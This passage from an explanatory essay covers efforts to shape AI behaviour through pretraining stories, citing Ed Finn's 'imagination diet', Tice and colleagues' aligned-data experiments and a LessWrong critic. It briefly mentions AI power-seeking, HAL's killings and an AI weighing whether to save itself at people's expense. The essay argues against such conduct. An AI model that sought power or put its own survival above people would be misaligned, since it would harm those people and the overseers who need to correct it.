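Ed Finn, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey of almost a hundred works of science fiction, accepts Anthropic's explanation and asks what to do about it. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history, with only an occasional story in which things go right. He uses the term "imagination diet" for what a mind takes in. He thinks removing accounts of people behaving badly isn't enough, because models "also need stories about robots behaving well."

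Finn thinks a list of values is of little use without examples of somebody applying them. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with reasons worked better than examples without them. Finn doesn't expect teaching values through stories to be easy. No set of stories can cover every situation, and he notes that giving people a reliable conscience is already hard.

The Next Web doubts that Anthropic can write stories about good AI as fast as the internet produces stories about evil AI. But Anthropic may not need as many. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, aligned examples made up only about 1 per cent of the text and still outweighed everything else the model had read about AI, at least on multiple-choice questions.

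None of this obliges novelists to write more optimistically about AI. The critic on LessWrong worries that blaming stories puts pressure on people to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Most of the writers did not know that anyone would train a model on their work, and a company that chooses to do so is responsible for the result. The critic would weakly favour leaving Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" out of pretraining, but would keep essays about why machines might seek power. A model could also learn reasons to seek power from histories of the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

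If the documents that Tice and colleagues used are a guide, the most useful story would show an AI that sees it could save itself at people's expense, considers it and decides not to. Clarke wrote something close to this in his novel *2010*, when Chandra tells HAL that the crew's plan for getting home will probably destroy him and HAL helps them anyway. Any model that has read about the murders aboard *Discovery* has probably read about HAL's choice too.
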